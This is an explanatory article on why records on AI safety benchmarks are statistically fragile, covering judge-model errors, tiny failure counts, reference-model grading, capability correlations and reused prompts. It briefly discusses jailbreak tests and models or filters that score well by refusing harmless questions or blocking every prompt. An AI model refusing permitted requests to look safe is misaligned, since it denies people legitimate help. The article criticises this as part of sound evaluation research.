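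Even a tiny test can show large progress over time. The USA Mathematical Olympiad has six problems worth 42 marks in total. The best model released before the 2025 olympiad scored just under 5% on it, while GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% on the 2026 olympiad. GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% on the 2026 olympiad, and a gap of a little over one mark is almost no evidence that GPT-5.5 is better.

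## Safety benchmarks: records measured by an error-prone judge

A program can mark an answer to an AIME question by comparing two whole numbers. It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's reply would help someone commit fraud, so safety researchers usually leave that decision to a second language model, called a judge. Judges make mistakes, which add to the sampling noise every benchmark has.

A safety record is also usually a low number. Refusal benchmarks, a common type of test described in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), consist of harmful questions that a model should decline to answer. One of them, SORRY-Bench, covers 44 categories of risk. A model sets a record by giving a smaller share of harmful answers than any earlier model. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*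 and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail shares like this, typically without confidence intervals.

### Rates near zero

The usual standard error formula is unreliable for the safest models. If a model gives no harmful answers in a test, the formula gives an error of zero, even though the model's true rate of harmful answers may be higher than zero. An upper limit on the true rate is more informative. If a model gives harmful answers to a share r of all such prompts, the probability that it gives none in a test of n prompts is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. A model with no failures in 200 prompts could therefore have a true rate of up to about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

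A model that fails on none of 200 prompts may be no safer than one that fails on two. If two equally safe models differ on two prompts, the same model will do better on both half the time. Telling a true failure rate of 0.5% from one of 1% with 80% power takes about 4,700 prompts if the models never fail on the same prompt, and fewer if they sometimes do.

Results for individual hazards are even less certain. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, gave each of eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. A model with no failures in 24 requests could have a true failure rate of up to 12%. Out of 192 answers in each category, the eight models together gave only three harmful ones on violent crime and seven on indiscriminate weapons, too few to show which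 model is safest in either category.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of prompts. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each category by how often real users ask about it. On a 2024 benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of prompts about sexual content. With their weights, that is about one self-harm failure per 90,000 queries and one sexual-content failure per 110. The paper gives a lower rate for sexual content, but that rate does not follow from its formula. A model that holds the record when all categories count equally could lose it when they are weighted by use.

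### What a judge's errors do to a score

Maple and colleagues report that their judge, a combination of language models, passed 16.4% of the answers people had labelled harmful and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The researchers had tuned it to miss few harmful answers, which tends to cause more false alarms.

If a share t of a model's answers is truly harmful, a judge with these error rates will on average report a share of

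0.836t + 0.379(1 − t) = 0.379 + 0.457t

With this judge, a true rate of 5% is measured as about 40%, and a true rate of 10% as about 42.5%. The safer model's lead shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.3. With 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error of that gap is 2.2 points, so the less safe model would appear safer about 15% of the time. With a perfect judge, the gap would be more than four standard errors. To get an equally clear result from this judge, researchers would need about 17,000 prompts per model.

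This example is only an illustration, because the 37.9% cannot apply to all the answers in the benchmark. If it did, no model could average below 37.9%, yet the overall rate was 11.1% for plain requests and 18.7% for the same requests reworded to get past a model's safeguards. The error rates come from a separate set of 859 answers to variations on just 15 requests. One person labelled nearly all of these answers, which were evidently harder to judge than most.

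### Grading against a reference model

MLCommons grades each model by dividing its rate of harmful answers by that of a fixed reference model. This division is meant to cancel some of the error the judge makes on both models.

False alarms pull the ratio of the two rates towards one because they add a similar amount to both. If the judge overlooked 16.4% of harmful answers but never flagged a safe one, both rates would shrink by the same factor and their ratio would be correct. The table applies the published error rates to four hypothetical models.

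| True rate | True ratio to reference | Correct grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | Very Good | 40.2% | 0.95 | Good |
| 10% (reference) | 1 | Good | 42.5% | 1 | Good |
| 20% | 2 | Fair | 47.0% | 1.11 | Good |
| 30% | 3 | Poor | 51.6% | 1.22 | Good |

The measured rates still put the models in the right order, so errors of this kind would not change which model holds the record if the test had enough prompts. The highest grade, Excellent, requires a rate of 0.1% or less. A test with 264 plain requests is too small to show this, because even with a perfect score the true rate could be as high as 1.1%.

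The ranking is reliable only if the judge makes the same errors on every model. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the errors may vary with the model, the hazard and the wording of the request, and so may not cancel out when models are compared. Three of their eight models gave fewer harmful answers to the reworded requests than to the plain ones. The researchers could not tell whether those models had recognised the attempt to get a harmful answer, had failed to understand the request, or had given answers that the judge misread.

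### Judges that treat models differently

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two systems both produce harmful answers 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. But the judge labels 46% of the first system's answers harmful and 60% of the second's, because it catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, while for the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

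Adding prompts makes this problem worse. With 1,000 prompts per system, the false 14-point gap is already more than six standard errors, so it would pass a significance test.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judges treat models differently. In one earlier study, two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's particular way of responding safely as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Another study found that measured rates changed with the length of the answers. Researchers rarely report a judge's error rates separately for each model.

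One remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have also labelled, then work backwards to the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. With the MLCommons error rates, the correction is

true rate = (measured rate − 0.379)/0.457

This turns 40.2% back into 5%. But dividing by 0.457 also enlarges the noise. The standard error of the 5-point gap becomes 4.8 points, so the comparison is no more conclusive than before. The formula converts the benchmark's overall rate of 11.1% to minus 59%, an impossible value that confirms those error rates do not fit most of the answers.

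A correction based on one model's answers can also make a comparison with another model less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. One judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind. Both 95% intervals excluded zero, so both results were statistically significant in the wrong direction. A different correction, which used labelled answers from each model, put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points.

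Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality for each model, measured as the share of correct answers it accepts plus the share of wrong answers it rejects, minus one. A perfect judge scores 1 and a random one 0. In his biology results, the judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. He did not test safety benchmarks, but the same calculation applies to them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that for some pairs of judge and model, 90% intervals based on raw judge scores missed the true value in all 1,000 random splits of the data.

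*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on safety, using 6,642 answers that people had rated for harm from 1 to 5. On a balanced sample of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

The paper's title overstates the result for ordinary use, because the researchers had people rate only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out the plain refusals that are easiest to recognise. But a low measured rate of harmful answers depends on the doubtful answers that remain. By the paper's counts, people considered only about 22% of the flagged answers harmful. The text attaches the percentages to the wrong counts, but it also says that higher harm ratings were rarer, which fits the lower figure. In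 one comparison of methods for getting past safeguards, the method with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

They also selected 41 types of request on which judges were more reliable, averaging 70% accuracy. A benchmark limited to these would produce more trustworthy records but could miss subtler kinds of harm.

### When two rates do not measure the same thing

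Even with a perfect judge, two success rates may not be comparable if the methods had different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that reported success rates of 89% for one method and 31% for another. The first method was counted as successful if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the second had only one attempt. A request that draws a harmful answer 1% of the time will draw at least one in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. A developer could make a model look safer by testing it with fewer attempts.

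The prompts themselves may not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activity, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A model can set a record on such a test by refusing harmless questions.

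Some scoring rules reward a model that makes no distinctions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models read records of an AI agent's actions and decide whether the actions were unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 53% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

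### Safety scores that follow capability

Many tests of truthfulness and bias use fixed answer choices, so they need no judge, but a high score on them may come from general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then calculated how closely the ranking of 26 chat models on each safety benchmark followed their ranking on capability. It reversed safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

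| Benchmark | What a high score means | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, answer given in the text | Answers correctly despite stereotypes | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Does not prefer stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
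| Three jailbreak tests | Withstands attempts to get past safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| BBQ, answer not given in the text | Does not fill the gap with a stereotype | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general ability than ordinary capability tests did with one another (about 0.68 on average). Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability and warned that companies can present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety. For example, Google DeepMind reported scores on the easier version of BBQ as evidence of safety, though BBQ includes that version only for comparison.

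A larger model may hold a real record on TruthfulQA even if its developer has found no new way to make models more honest.

These correlations describe the models of one period. More capable models are often newer, and their developers may have given them more safety training, so a high correlation does not prove that capability alone raised the scores. Most of the bias and jailbreak correlations in the table are between about −0.4 and 0.4, which with only 26 models is compatible with no relationship.

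Wang and colleagues show that correlations between benchmarks can be misleading when few models are tested. The share of safe records that models correctly recognised on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.85 with an exam benchmark among the first nine models they tested, but only 0.16 among 20. R-Judge also had a correlation of −0.64 with AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, but this disappeared when they increased the number of models from 7 to 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, the correlation was 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative, a quarter of the time.

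Which model ranked safest also depended on the test. Of the 18 models, Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on AgentHarm but recognised only 4% of the safe records on R-Judge, the lowest share. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails gets credit for safety. Llama 3.1 8B was among the least capable of the 18, which may partly explain its lead.

### Training on public safety prompts

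The examples used to train models to refuse harmful requests may include prompts from public benchmarks. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared one collection of safety training data with three refusal tests. The collection overlapped with 196 of 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word, but with only 2 of 520 from AdvBench and 3 of 200 from the harmful part of XSTest. The overlap alone does not show how much scores rose. Safety benchmarks also often report results for many hazards separately, which makes tuning easier.

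Fresh prompts can reveal such practice if they are as hard as the old ones. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) replaced the prompts of a public 2024 benchmark and tested 14 models on both versions with the same judge. Scores fell by 0.06 on average, on a scale where 1 means refusing everything. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and from fourth place to ninth, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 0.90 to 0.91.

A drop of 0.19 on several hundred prompts is too large for sampling noise to explain. But the researchers had also made the prompts more realistic and harder to refuse, so the drop can't be attributed to reuse alone. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tied for first with perfect scores on both versions because their companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Their shared record therefore measures the filters rather than how the models would have answered.

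The same difficulty affects tests of separate safety filters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), one filter's accuracy fell from 64.8% on public prompts to 24.1% on 145 new ones, but the new prompts were less openly harmful. Even rewording a question without changing its meaning can alter a model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models often answered a reworded question correctly after failing the original, as well as the reverse. Failures on reworded prompts are therefore weak evidence of memorisation unless they clearly outnumber the improvements.

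### Why nobody knows the share of false safety records

No published study appears to have estimated what share of safety benchmark records is false. To apply the methods used for SWE-bench Verified, researchers would need dated scores for all attempts, whether or not they set a record, and every model's result on every prompt. They would also need fresh prompts of the same difficulty to measure the effect of test-set reuse.

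The largest gap is the lack of human labels. Human labels for a random sample of each model's answers, including those the judge passed, would show whether the judge's errors favour one model. In the earlier example with true rates of 5% and 10%, the safer model's measured lead would disappear if the judge flagged that model's safe answers just 2.4 percentage points more often than its rival's.

Measuring that difference with a standard error of one point would take about 4,700 labelled safe answers from each model, but MLCommons had 859 labelled answers from 12 models combined. If the judge flagged only 5% of safe answers, about 950 per model would be enough.
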